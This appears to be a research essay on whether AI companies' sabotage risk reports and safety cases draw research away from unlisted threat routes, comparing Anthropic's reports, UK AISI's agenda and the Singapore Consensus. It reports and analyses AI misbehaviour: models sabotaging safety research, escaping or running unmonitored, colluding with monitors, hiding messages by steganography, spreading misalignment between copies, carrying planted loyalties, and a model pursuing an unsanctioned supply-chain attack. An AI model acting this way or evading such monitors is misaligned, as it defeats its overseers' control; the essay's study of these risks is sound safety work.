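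Another way to look for a loss of research is to compare a topic's output with its own past. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production* extrapolated the 2019 trend in ten medical journals to estimate how many studies on other topics they would have published without the pandemic. This method needs no comparison group, but it needs a steady trend, which AI safety research probably lacks.

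### Evidence from a list of diseases

American drug policy offers a closer parallel to a list of threat routes. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a new drug against a listed tropical disease has received a voucher for faster review of another drug. Companies have sold these vouchers for between $67.5 million and $350 million, so research on a listed disease can earn a kind of credit with a known price.

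Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, counted drug development programmes, including those that had not reached human trials. They compared the listed diseases with other infectious diseases and found a statistically significant positive effect. But they were reluctant to credit the voucher, because work on infectious diseases in general had followed a similar trend and they weren't fully confident in their statistical model.

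Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, found no significant effect. They counted mostly later-stage clinical trials and used heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke as the comparison group, partly because the voucher was unlikely to affect research on those diseases. They also compared trials in the American registry with trials registered elsewhere. Because Congress's plan was public a year before it took effect, they repeated the analysis with an earlier starting date and got the same result.

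The two studies disagree about whether the list helped the diseases on it, partly because they counted different things and used different diseases for comparison. Neither set out to measure a loss for unlisted diseases. Aerts and colleagues were unlikely to find one because they chose comparison diseases that they expected to be unaffected. In Kerr and colleagues' data, new programmes for other infectious diseases rose in 2007 and stayed near the higher level, so if the voucher took any programmes from those diseases as a group, it only made the increase smaller.

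### What to count

Papers are the easiest measure to collect, but authors can relabel their work. Suppose ten papers help only with a listed route, ten help only with an unlisted route, and ten papers on monitoring help with both. Each route has 20 papers. If the abstracts of the monitoring papers start mentioning only the listed route, a count based on abstracts will show research on the unlisted route falling by half, though nobody has changed what they study. To avoid this, researchers could define each route before looking at the counts, use the same definitions for every year, and classify papers by their methods without knowing when they appeared. They should also report papers that help with several routes as a separate category, because assigning each one to a single route would create false differences between routes.

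Paper counts also miss unpublished company work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several safety teams at OpenAI but no public alignment agenda. A company that starts writing risk reports might publish less on a listed route because its researchers are busy preparing internal evidence.

Grants show what funders meant to support, and they usually come before the papers. But researchers may end up doing work that doesn't match the grant's title, as happened during the pandemic. Applicants may also describe old projects in a funder's preferred terms. Public grants also leave out what companies spend on their own staff.

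Evaluations are closer to what a safety case needs, but counting them would give an afternoon's automated test the same weight as a six-month study with human participants. A company that releases models twice as often may run its standard tests twice as often without doing any new research. A route that is hard to test, such as gradual loss of human influence, will have a low count even if many people are working on it.

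The stage of research matters for any of these measures. *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019) reports on a study of a similar voucher for rare childhood diseases. The study found no increase in the number of drugs starting trials, but drugs for these diseases became more likely than drugs for rare adult diseases to move from the first phase of trials to the second. Listing a threat route might likewise turn existing prototypes into usable tests without producing many new projects.

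Comparing absolute increases can also give a different result from comparing growth rates. Kerr and colleagues found that new programmes for the more common tropical diseases rose from 21 to 53 a year, and those for rarer ones from 2 to 12. The common diseases gained more programmes, but the percentage increase was about three times as large for the rarer ones. In the invented example, if the unlisted route had risen from 10 papers to 25, the estimated effect would still be 15 papers, but a comparison of growth rates would show no effect because both routes would have grown 2.5-fold.

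Staff time would be the best measure of displacement, because the argument is about scarce researchers moving from one route to another, but it is also the hardest to get. Outsiders can estimate how many people work at an organisation but rarely how they divide their time, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* acknowledges that it missed some organisations. A company could settle much of the question by publishing how many researcher-months it spends on each route before and after a change to its list.

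Without such figures, researchers can interview the people who write safety cases. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting and reviewing the pilot supported changes in training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This change in priorities fits both displacement and the view that safety cases expose neglected problems, so an interviewer would need to ask which projects the team stopped or postponed to make room. Even then, people will remember a project they cancelled more easily than one they never got round to proposing.

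## What changed in Anthropic's risk reports and in its research

No AI company publishes how many researcher-months it spends on each threat route. Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public substitute because they show one company revising the same argument over ten months, and its staff have described some of what changed as a result of writing them. The series has five parts: a pilot in October 2025, a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the first regular Risk Report later that month, an update on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and another Risk Report in August.

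These are fewer than five separate observations. Anthropic notes in the February Risk Report that its section on sabotage by models is nearly identical to the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic reused much of the wording in April. A route missing from both February documents therefore counts as one omission.

### Pathways that came and went

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 lists eight of the pilot's nine pathways. It omits the one in which a model leaks confidential company information onto the open internet. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission where it introduces the eight. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut the list to six, dropping the pathways about sabotage at other AI developers and distorting government decisions because only a small group of outside customers could use the model.

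Leaks were a surprising pathway to drop, because in the pilot Anthropic called them the least well-mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. A leak takes little skill, and the company's precautions were patchy. Anthropic based part of its reassurance on a small test in which the model came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run ten times. Zero leaks in 110 independent runs would still be compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2.7%, and these runs were not independent because each scenario was repeated.

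Anthropic had a good reason to rank leaks low. A leak would do harm indirectly, by weakening the company, which raises the risk of catastrophe only if Anthropic's success lowers that risk. But once Anthropic dropped the pathway, it no longer had to show in later reports whether its precautions against leaks had improved. It could still get credit for work on them, because wider automatic monitoring of its own use of its models, which it proposed in the pilot report, would catch both leaks and sabotage.

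For each pathway, Anthropic rates how much reassurance it gets from the model's apparent lack of harmful tendencies and how much from monitoring and similar safeguards. The ratings below are for October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, in that order.

| Pathway | Lack of harmful tendencies | Monitoring and similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | strong, strong, moderate | weak, weak, weak |
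| Targeted sabotage of safety research | moderate, moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate, moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | moderate, moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate, moderate |
| Corrupted training data for later models | strong, strong, moderate | moderate, moderate, weak |
| Leaks | moderate, –, – | weak, –, – |
| Escape to outside computers | moderate, moderate, moderate | strong, moderate, weak |
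| Unmonitored operation inside the company | moderate, moderate, weak | weak, weak, weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | moderate, moderate, – | moderate, moderate, – |
| Distorted government decisions | strong, strong, – | moderate, weak, – |

Six pathways appear in all three editions and have 12 ratings between them. From October to April, five of the 12 fell and none rose. The overall verdict stayed at "very low" through April, when Anthropic added that the risk was higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic raised the verdict to "low".

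When the rating for a listed pathway falls, researchers have a specific weakness to fix before the next report. The growth in capability that lowered the rating presumably weakened the defences against unlisted routes too, but those routes aren't rated. A list could plausibly keep a company's attention on the listed pathways in this way, though the ratings don't show whether anyone left other work to make the fixes.

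Anthropic also changed some of its exclusions. In February, it counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but kept the harmful side effects of misaligned actions, and it gave no reason where it stated the exclusion. The pathways had always been mainly about deliberate acts, so Anthropic may only have been matching the stated scope to the argument. But Google DeepMind's framework also leaves out mistakes, and two companies omitting the same well-documented hazard is somewhat better evidence than one that the exclusion is becoming fixed.

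Anthropic also weakened its residual claim. In the October pilot, it argued that its evidence largely dealt with any sabotage-related pathway that posed severe risks. In February and April, it claimed only that the listed pathways and others like them covered the vast majority of the risk. A single severe pathway that got past the safeguards would refute the October claim, but Anthropic could accept such a finding and keep the later claim, which allows for some remaining risk. The later claim is therefore easier to defend, and outside researchers have less to gain from finding an exception to it.

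### When the test routes first appeared

Research on a threat route began no later than the earliest study of it that Anthropic cites. It may have begun earlier, in work that Anthropic didn't cite.

| Route | Research under way by | First treatment in a report | Separate pathway by April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of safety research | December 2024 | October 2025 | Yes, two |
| Spreading misalignment | December 2024, on faults that could start it | February 2026 | No |
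| Collusion among many systems | No cited study specific to it | October 2025, among Anthropic's own models | No |
| Engineered misalignment | February 2025 | October 2025 | Only if a model does the engineering |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No cited study specific to it | None | No |

The threat route of sabotaging safety research fits the view that existing research shapes the format of safety cases. Ten months before the pilot, researchers published a test of whether models can plan around inconsistent monitoring, and Anthropic used it as evidence. But Anthropic was preparing safety cases long before the pilot, so the expected format may have prompted some of this research.

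Spreading misalignment fits that view less well. The studies Anthropic cites are mainly about faults that appear in unusual circumstances, and don't examine how one copy of a model might pass a fault to another. Anthropic therefore discussed the route before it had much dedicated research to draw on. An incident with xAI's chatbot Grok may have helped prompt that discussion. For a period in July 2025, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research treats this as an example of a stray trait spreading during use.

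Anthropic's pilot report briefly considered collusion, in the form of a model acting as a monitor and deliberately overlooking bad behaviour. The February report gave collusion its own subsection. Staff had spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings where Claude models did the scoring or monitoring, and they found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. But they read only a handful of transcripts from one of the main sabotage tests. They also ran a few small tests in which a model had a reason to cover for another copy of itself, and relied largely on an older Claude model to grade the results. All of this work used one company's models, so it is weak evidence about collusion between different companies' systems.

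Gradual loss of human influence has no pathway of its own, but the February reports came close to covering it in a list of assumptions. Anthropic assumed that no major government relied on a Claude model heavily enough for the model to sway high-stakes decisions, and that people still took part in all critical safety and security research. Evidence against either assumption would call the report into doubt. Anthropic was therefore watching for heavy reliance on AI, but it treated reliance as an opportunity for a misaligned model, not as a danger in itself. In April the company weakened even this limited coverage by dropping the government pathway and replacing the list of assumptions with a short general statement about when it would redo the analysis.

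### Spreading misalignment

Anthropic's February argument about spreading misalignment has three steps. First, a copy of the model that turns hostile in unusual circumstances probably can't cause a catastrophe within a single session, so it would have to pass on its aims or plan. Second, the channels open to it carry plain text, which employees or automatic monitors may read. Third, if the text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice, and most routes to catastrophe would take at least that long to become irreversible.

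How reassuring this is depends on whether the chances of noticing are independent. If 300 copies pick up the text and each independently gives somebody a 1% chance of noticing, the spread escapes notice only about 5% of the time. But if the text looks harmless to every reader, 300 copies offer little more protection than one. Mallen suggests in a footnote that a model might pass on tendencies through text with no visible sign of them. He considers this speculative and expects that any serious behaviour it caused in current models would be noticeable.

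In April, Anthropic kept the argument and added that misalignment could also spread over the open internet, where there is less monitoring. It judged this risk low because few people outside the company had access to Mythos Preview, a reason that would not apply to a widely released model. Anthropic also left a related problem out of its pathway on corrupted training data, which is that a new model trained on an older model's outputs often picks up some of the older model's tendencies. It gave two reasons for leaving this out. The transfer can happen without the older model doing anything misaligned, and Anthropic expects later safeguards to account for it.

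The April update also makes an argument that bears on rare faults. Anthropic expects that a model that attempted sabotage at all would probably do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. In support, Anthropic imagines a model that decides independently at each of many good opportunities whether to attempt sabotage. The chance of exactly one attempt is then at most about 37%, so the chance of either no attempt or several is at least about 63%.

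That calculation is correct, but much of the 63% is cases with no attempt. At the rate that makes a single attempt most likely, the model makes no attempt 37% of the time, one attempt 37% and several attempts 26%. Among the cases with any attempt, 58% have only one, and that proportion would be higher for a rarer fault. Copies that share an aim and a plan would also not decide independently, so the calculation offers little reassurance about misalignment that has already spread.

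In May 2026, Mallen argued that the spread of misalignment during use is the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently hostile. A model that becomes misaligned later doesn't have to hide its aims through most of its training and testing, as one misaligned from the start would, because the fault may never have appeared in a test. Ambitious long-term aims also tend to persist, since a copy that has them gains helpers by passing them on. Mallen agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Mythos Preview was low, mainly because the model was poor at long, stealthy plans, but he expected that limitation to disappear soon.

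Mallen considers two replies that Anthropic might then make. First, it might say that earlier models never spread misalignment, so a slightly better model won't either. Mallen objects that growing capability is what would make the spread possible, so the behavior of earlier models gives limited reassurance. Second, Anthropic might say that early attempts would come at random moments and usually fail where people could see them. Mallen answers that a misaligned copy might wait for a good opportunity. This seems right for a copy with long-term aims, but he acknowledges that a copy that cares only about its current task has less reason to wait.

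Mallen also compared the documents other companies had published with particular models:

| Company and model | What Mallen found |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis of loss of control, though the company has discussed a related concern elsewhere |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No substantive analysis of loss of control |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | More relevant evidence, for instance on monitoring, but no analysis of spread |
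| Meta, Muse Spark | An overall assessment of loss of control that doesn't mention spread |

Several companies omitted the same route, mostly because they had published little analysis of misalignment. Only Meta's document resembles Anthropic's closely enough to make the omission noticeable. This pattern is more consistent with a new practice than with companies copying one another's lists.

Mallen credits only the Mythos update with discussing the spread of misalignment, although Anthropic had published almost the same discussion in February. He also writes that no later section of the update refers to it, but the pathway on targeted sabotage mentions it briefly. His main criticism still holds, because neither the overall alignment assessment nor the final verdict mentions spread. In February, Anthropic had named self-spreading misalignment as a remaining risk in the government pathway,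 but it dropped that pathway, including the mention of this risk, in April.

Mallen asked for a separate pathway for spread. He also asked for the overall assessment to discuss whether a model's aims stay the same throughout its use, which would not have required another pathway. The August edition has eight pathways, three of them about sabotage of research and development. February's list also has eight, including two about sabotage of safety research at Anthropic and one about sabotage of research at other developers. Anthropic therefore seems to have restored the two pathways it left out in April without adding the one Mallen wanted.

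An omission that continues after a specific public request is better evidence of hardening than the original omission. But Anthropic had only about three months to respond, and it may consider the existing pathway on unmonitored operation close enough. Mallen calls that pathway the nearest match but notes that misalignment can spread without an unmonitored copy.

### Misalignment that somebody engineers

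The pilot excluded deliberate human wrongdoing, which includes secretly training a model to serve a faction, and Anthropic repeated that exclusion in February. The February Risk Report does cover human misuse, but mainly misuse involving chemical and biological weapons. In the report's section on automated research, Anthropic also warns that faster research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries. That is one reason to worry about hidden loyalties, but the section's safeguards are for research capabilities and dangerous goals in general.

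The exclusion removed only the part of the route in which a person engineers the misalignment. Since the pilot, Anthropic has listed a pathway in which an AI model does so by corrupting the training data of its successors. Filters and spot checks on training data could also catch a person's tampering, so some work on the listed part would also apply to the excluded part.

Anthropic discussed human tampering mostly as a limitation of its safeguards. In February, it said these safeguards might work less well against misalignment planted by a skilled adversary, who could give the model a detailed plan, but that the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the adversary hadn't foreseen. In April, it added that its monitoring works partly because models know little about it, an advantage that a well-informed adversary could remove. It thought such an attempt very unlikely.

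Anthropic also concedes in the April update that narrow, deliberately planted behaviour is especially hard to find in an alignment assessment. It was somewhat reassured by having included real data from its staff's use of the model. Such data are good for finding faults that show up in ordinary work, but less useful against an adversary, who can choose a trigger that ordinary work is unlikely to contain.

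By August, Anthropic's definition of misalignment included the kind that a person engineers, and the company claimed that the risk from this kind was low. Even without a new pathway for this route, research on finding planted aims could now count directly as evidence for that claim.

Some of that research was already under way. Anthropic's staff deliberately train misaligned models to test whether auditors can detect the misalignment. In one study, they gave a model a hidden objective and then needed intensive further training to stop it from readily revealing it. In a 2026 study, they trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

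These exercises could count as evidence in the February reports because every pathway relied on the alignment assessment they tested. They also produced methods that might find an outsider's tampering. The February exclusion therefore didn't stop research relevant to the excluded route, which counts against a strong version of the displacement argument. However, the research didn't test the hardest case, a loyalty that a skilled insider has worked to hide. The three models it used had no training in concealment, which made them much easier to catch, and the scope of the February reports gave Anthropic little reason to study the insider case.

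### What the drafting changed

Bowman recounts that Anthropic originally planned for the pilot to show separately that the model couldn't carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. Any one of these arguments would also have covered unlisted routes. But without monitoring, current models could already do a fair amount of harm. The team couldn't rule out rare lapses into misaligned behaviour, and no leading company had all the infrastructure it would need to show that staff could catch every attempt. The team therefore listed specific pathways and combined its evidence differently for each one.

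So Anthropic came to depend on a list of pathways partly because more general arguments had failed. The choice of pathways matters more as a result, because an argument made one pathway at a time gives less assurance about a pathway nobody has examined. In April, Anthropic partly returned to general arguments. It first assessed the model's alignment and the company's monitoring in general, then applied both assessments to the six pathways.

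Bowman says that working with a real model changed the team's focus "quite dramatically" from its earlier exercises on hypothetical models. This exercise revealed both the neglected interpretability method and the untracked file permissions problem. They are good evidence that writing a safety case can expose neglected work that its argument needs, but neither is a new threat route.

Bowman and colleagues add that drafting and review led them to revise their threat models substantially, so the list was still open to change at that stage. The exercise also supported changes in training. Anthropic explains in the pilot that its training of Opus 4 had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. The company moved away from this in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Reasoning that leaves less out would help monitors on many routes, including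 some that aren't on the list.

The pilot has an appendix listing projects that the team identified while writing, mainly to help the company set its priorities. One project was to automatically monitor internal use across most of Anthropic's tools. The team thought a version able to block actions could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. By February, Anthropic had moved its monitors to a stronger model and expanded the tests of their quality. The monitors checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. They still didn't cover every internal tool.

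This is the clearest public evidence that a risk report led to later safety work, though Anthropic might have improved its monitors anyway as its staff used the models more. The project addressed the listed pathways, but it also protected against leaks, which were no longer listed, and probably against some spreading misalignment. Neither Bowman nor the reports mention anyone leaving research on an unlisted route to work on the project. There is therefore much better evidence that the pilot created priorities than that it took people away from other work.

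### What outside reviewers caught

METR had unusually broad access for the pilot, including an unredacted draft and permission to request information from many parts of Anthropic. According to Bowman and colleagues, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the assessed level of risk but raised doubts about some of the evidence and arguments, as did a separate review by an internal team that challenges the company's alignment work. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews and listed some of the suggested improvements in an appendix. After the main draft, they edited the report to describe the existing situation more clearly and didn't use that period to add safeguards.

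Anthropic revised its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in response to METR's review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence in the 11 February version generally clear, but says some places needed more analysis. Anthropic sent a new version on 3 March, which METR (2026) also reviewed, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. A response within three weeks suggests that the company took the review seriously, although clarifying the analysis of listed pathways is a smaller concession than adding a new one.

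METR made a more serious objection about automated research, that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up short of full automation. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to take account of them. But the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support its claim that the risk is very low.

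By August, Anthropic was addressing partial speed-up directly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code for its main products and systems, and that this had made its AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with noticeably less confidence than before, partly because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure. METR's criticism may have prompted this fuller treatment, but the speed-up had also become hard to ignore inside the company, so Anthropic might have covered it anyway.

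METR found this omission within a section that Anthropic had given it to review. Mallen found his by reading the published text and considering what else could go wrong. An outside reviewer with access to private evidence can readily test a listed pathway, but whether the reviewer looks for unlisted ones depends more on what the company asks for. Anthropic could ask METR to propose its own pathways before reading the list, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

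Safeguards can fail even for threats that are on the list. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its filters against biological weapons, one of its most closely studied threats, switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. thezvi was sceptical of the risk reports at first but now values them because Anthropic uses them to disclose alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

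## What companies, government institutes and funders chose to study

Up to April 2026, Anthropic's risk reports included pathways for sabotage of safety research but none for spreading misalignment, collusion among many systems or gradual loss of human influence. They covered engineered misalignment only where an AI model was responsible for it. If leaving out a pathway reduces research on that route, these four routes should have received less research in the wider field too, at least from people who want their work to count in a safety case.

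Published research priorities do not show a general decline in attention to threat routes left out of safety cases. Between May 2025 and July 2026, collusion and gradual loss of human influence became more prominent. Engineered misalignment became less prominent in one major list, and spreading misalignment hardly appeared in any. Most of the reasons institutes gave for taking up new topics were unrelated to safety cases. However, a list of priorities shows what people think deserves research, and a topic can rise on it while few people work on that topic.

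### Company agendas

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of the company's alignment team thought were important. They wanted to help outside researchers who were unsure what technical work AI developers would find useful. The list isn't comprehensive, and it includes many topics that Anthropic wanted to see progress on but didn't have the capacity to invest in itself.

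That admission supports one premise of the displacement argument, that safety staff are so scarce that work on one problem comes at the expense of another. It is not evidence that safety cases caused the shortage. Anthropic published the list months before its pilot risk report, although its staff were already preparing to write safety cases.

Collusion comes up in the section on AI control, where one AI system (the monitor) checks the inputs and outputs of another (the actor). The monitor's failures might be concentrated in the cases where the actor misbehaves, either because the actor has tricked it or because the two are colluding. The broader problem of many interacting AI systems comes up at the end, under "Miscellaneous". There Anthropic notes that a group of systems can fail through poor coordination even if each one is aligned with human values. It suggests borrowing from human government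 by restricting what each system may do, or rewarding cooperative behaviour, and learning the rules from observation.

Anthropic's February 2026 report covered collusion between a monitor and the model it watches, but not the broader problem of collusion. The company's researchers had already linked this narrower version to a particular safeguard, so the choice fits the view that safety-case formats follow research.

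The agenda is also structured like a safety case. Anthropic explains that current systems are safe mainly because they lack dangerous abilities. Later systems might be safe because they are well enough aligned, or because safeguards would stop them even if they tried to do harm. These are the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments of Clymer and colleagues. Safety-case thinking may have shaped the agenda, or both may reflect a view that most of the field already held. Gradual loss of human influence does not fit naturally into the agenda, because it can happen without any system misbehaving.

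Some of the recommended work could still help with routes that nobody has listed. Developers may not know in advance what a dangerous failure looks like, so Anthropic suggests tools that flag any unusual computation inside a model. It also suggests looking for inputs on which a strong model behaves in ways that a weaker model would not predict, a problem it believed nobody had explored. Such a tool might catch the first copy of a model to adopt a strange aim. It would work less well once most copies shared the aim, because the aim would no longer be unusual, and it would hardly help with gradual loss of influence, where each decision looks ordinary.

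The other two leading companies provide less material for comparison. Google DeepMind's researchers have identified risks from interacting agents, which could include collusion, but the company's safety framework leaves these risks out. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda in 2025, so there is no baseline for measuring later changes.

### Research that earns no credit in a risk report

Anthropic's work on the labour market is a possible counterexample to the displacement argument, because the company does not use it in its verdicts on catastrophic risk. The two editions of a list of research priorities agreed by researchers, officials and company staff show that this work continued. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's Economic Index for data on how people use AI and which professions it affects. *The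 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also cites a 2026 study in which Anthropic proposed a new measure of AI's effects on jobs.

Anthropic was still publishing labour research after it began writing risk reports. This rules out a strong version of the displacement argument, in which a company stops studying whatever earns no credit. A weaker version remains possible, because Anthropic might have done more labour research if it had not been writing the reports.

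Labour research also uses data that the company collects anyway, and it interests governments, journalists and customers. The one-lab model omits these benefits and includes only risk reduction and credit in a safety case. Research on a threat route is more likely to be displaced if it lacks such additional benefits. Research on spreading misalignment may lack them, since few people outside the field have heard of this route.

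Labour data could help research on gradual loss of influence, because people who are no longer needed for work may lose some of their bargaining power. But the number of tasks that AI performs is a poor measure of who makes decisions. A company could automate most of its paperwork and leave its managers fully in charge, or automate very little and let an AI system choose its strategy.

### The UK institute from 2024 to 2026

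Staff at UK AISI don't have to justify releasing a model, so they have less reason than company researchers to avoid studying threat routes that safety cases leave out. They have been unusually open about using safety cases to choose research. When UK AISI announced its programme of safety case sketches in 2024, it expected the work to "inform prioritisation", including decisions about where more research was needed. It had already begun collaborating with Apollo Research, Redwood Research, GovAI and two leading AI companies.

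In the 2024 announcement, UK AISI explained why it was concentrating on loss of control and autonomy. Existing models could not cause an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to show that they did not pose that risk. More capable models would need other arguments, and UK AISI wanted to start working on these well before anyone had to write a full safety case. The announcement covers only this programme, so it doesn't show what proportion of the institute's work depended on safety cases.

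In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute and would focus on risks with security implications, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. This topic gained staff because a government department wanted it studied.

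UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* followed on 6 May (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). UK AISI considers three criteria when choosing topics: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to deal with it. Usefulness to a safety case is not one of the criteria. The agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

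Safety cases have more influence on the work within some of these areas. UK AISI says they help it prioritise its experiments on safeguards, control and alignment. Its Autonomous Systems team first maps the dangers with methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. The team then uses safety-case sketches to find weaknesses in the planned controls, and builds tests for the abilities a model would need to exploit those weaknesses. It therefore does not rely only on the sketches to identify threat routes.

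All five test routes have some connection to the agenda, but the plans for sabotage are the most specific. UK AISI's Control team had built ControlArena, a set of simulated company systems in which an AI agent does legitimate work while trying to complete a hidden harmful task. The team planned to focus on four harmful tasks: stealing model weights, stealing secrets, running unauthorised copies of a model inside the company, and sabotaging safety research.

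Five months later, Anthropic's pilot report included pathways that closely matched all four. The research plan came before the published list, as we would expect if formats follow research. But the institute was already working with AI companies and Redwood Research, so people on both sides may have settled on these threats together before either document appeared.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pathway on leaks of confidential information and kept those on escape, unmonitored operation and sabotage. If listing a pathway attracts research, experiments on stealing secrets should have fallen behind experiments on the other three tasks after that date. All four tasks share a set of tools, so comparing them would control for many other causes. The comparison might still miss a real effect, because four tasks are a small sample and UK AISI has no duty to follow Anthropic's list.

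To study collusion, UK AISI planned to test whether AI systems can coordinate after a developer has restricted communication between them. One kind of test is a Schelling game, in which players who can't talk to each other try to make the same choice. Another tests for steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text. The institute also wanted to improve defences such as paraphrasing, which rewords a message and so may destroy a hidden code.

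These tests mostly concern agents inside one developer's systems. UK AISI comes closer to studying collusion between companies' systems in its societal resilience work, which planned to track instability in markets or communications caused by many interacting agents. But such instability can arise without collusion, and a market can look calm while sellers quietly agree to keep prices high.

The agenda does not list spreading misalignment as a problem. It does include finding behaviour too rare to show up in a limited number of tests. That work could reveal the fault that starts the spread, but researchers would still need to study whether one copy of a model can pass the fault to another.

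UK AISI's planned research on engineered misalignment covered adversaries who corrupt a model's training data or change its weights to control its behaviour or goals. The institute classed these as attacks by third parties. A hidden loyalty is harder to prevent when an employee of the developer plants it, because that employee may control the data, the training and some of the checks.

The topics closest to gradual loss of human influence are overreliance on AI and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Both belong to societal resilience, which UK AISI described as a new research activity for 2025. It added this work because nobody knew how quickly important sectors would adopt AI or how well British society would cope. The institute that had done most to promote safety cases therefore created a separate research area for a subject close to the threat route that is hardest to fit into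 one. This is good evidence that safety cases did not generally displace research on omitted routes there, though the agenda doesn't give the number of staff in each area.

Early in 2026, UK AISI began hiring for another new team, on risks from AI agents. In the job advertisement, it said that risk models for loss of control were "far less developed" than those for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and that practical safeguards beyond the usual alignment and control work were underexplored. UK AISI therefore treated thin evidence as a reason to hire, although the displacement argument holds that thin evidence keeps research away.

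The advertisement also suggests that listing a route is not enough to develop research on it. Loss of control had been a focus of the institute's safety-case programme since 2024, but two years later the risk models for it still lagged behind. Loss of control may be harder to model.

As of June 2026, UK AISI still listed control, alignment, human influence and societal resilience among the examples of research areas on its website. Its more recent work also responds to events. In October, UK AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and separately set out the technical practices it thought AI companies most urgently needed.

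### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus provides the best available comparison over time, because people with similar backgrounds wrote two editions 14 months apart for the same purpose. More than 100 people contributed to each edition, from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The table compares how the two editions and UK AISI's agenda treat the five test routes.

| Test route | UK AISI, May 2025 | Singapore, May 2025 | Singapore, July 2026 |
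|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of safety research | Named, with planned tests | Sabotage in general | Sabotage in general, and unverified AI overseers |
| Spreading misalignment | Rare faults only | Not named | Not named |
| Collusion among many systems | Named, mainly within one company | Multi-agent failures in general | Named |
| Engineered misalignment | Poisoned data and models | Test models with planted backdoors | Outsiders hijacking agents |
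| Gradual loss of human influence | Overreliance on AI | Passing mention | Named in two sections |

Coverage of gradual loss of human influence changed most. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues mentioned it only as "passively ceding control" in their definition of loss of control. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann described how AI systems could slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. They recommended studying this process and designing institutions to prevent it, for example by changing market rules to account for AI participants.

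The 2026 edition relies on a paper on the subject by Kulveit and colleagues from January 2025. The first edition came out four months after that paper but doesn't cite it. A route can therefore be missing from a list of priorities for a while after researchers have described it, and then be added without appearing in any company's pathways. The 2026 edition also cites two later works, so research on the subject had continued.

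Collusion also gained attention in the new edition, which has a section on making AI systems trustworthy when they interact. The section covers collusion along with poor coordination and conflict. Five of the works it cites appeared after the first edition, but they concern interactions between AI systems in general, so they indicate growth in the wider subject more than in research on collusion itself. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers have made progress on such problems in older fields but have not yet applied the techniques to the most capable AI systems.

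By contrast, engineered misalignment received less attention in the second edition, which dropped the first edition's section on "model organisms". These are models that researchers deliberately make faulty to test safety methods. One example was a model with a backdoor of the kind a malicious person might insert. Tegmark and colleagues noted that a survey had found this research underrepresented despite its importance. The second edition gives more attention to attacks on AI agents, but these mostly involve outsiders who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, not a loyalty built into the model during training.

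The sections on measurement science, targeted editing of models and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down) also disappeared. Some of their content moved elsewhere; the problem of valid measurement, for example, now comes up under benchmarks. Casper and Mindermann explain their main additions but not these removals, which could reflect a loss of interest or just a tidier structure. Anthropic's staff continued to train faulty models for auditing exercises in 2026, so a general retreat from that work is unlikely.

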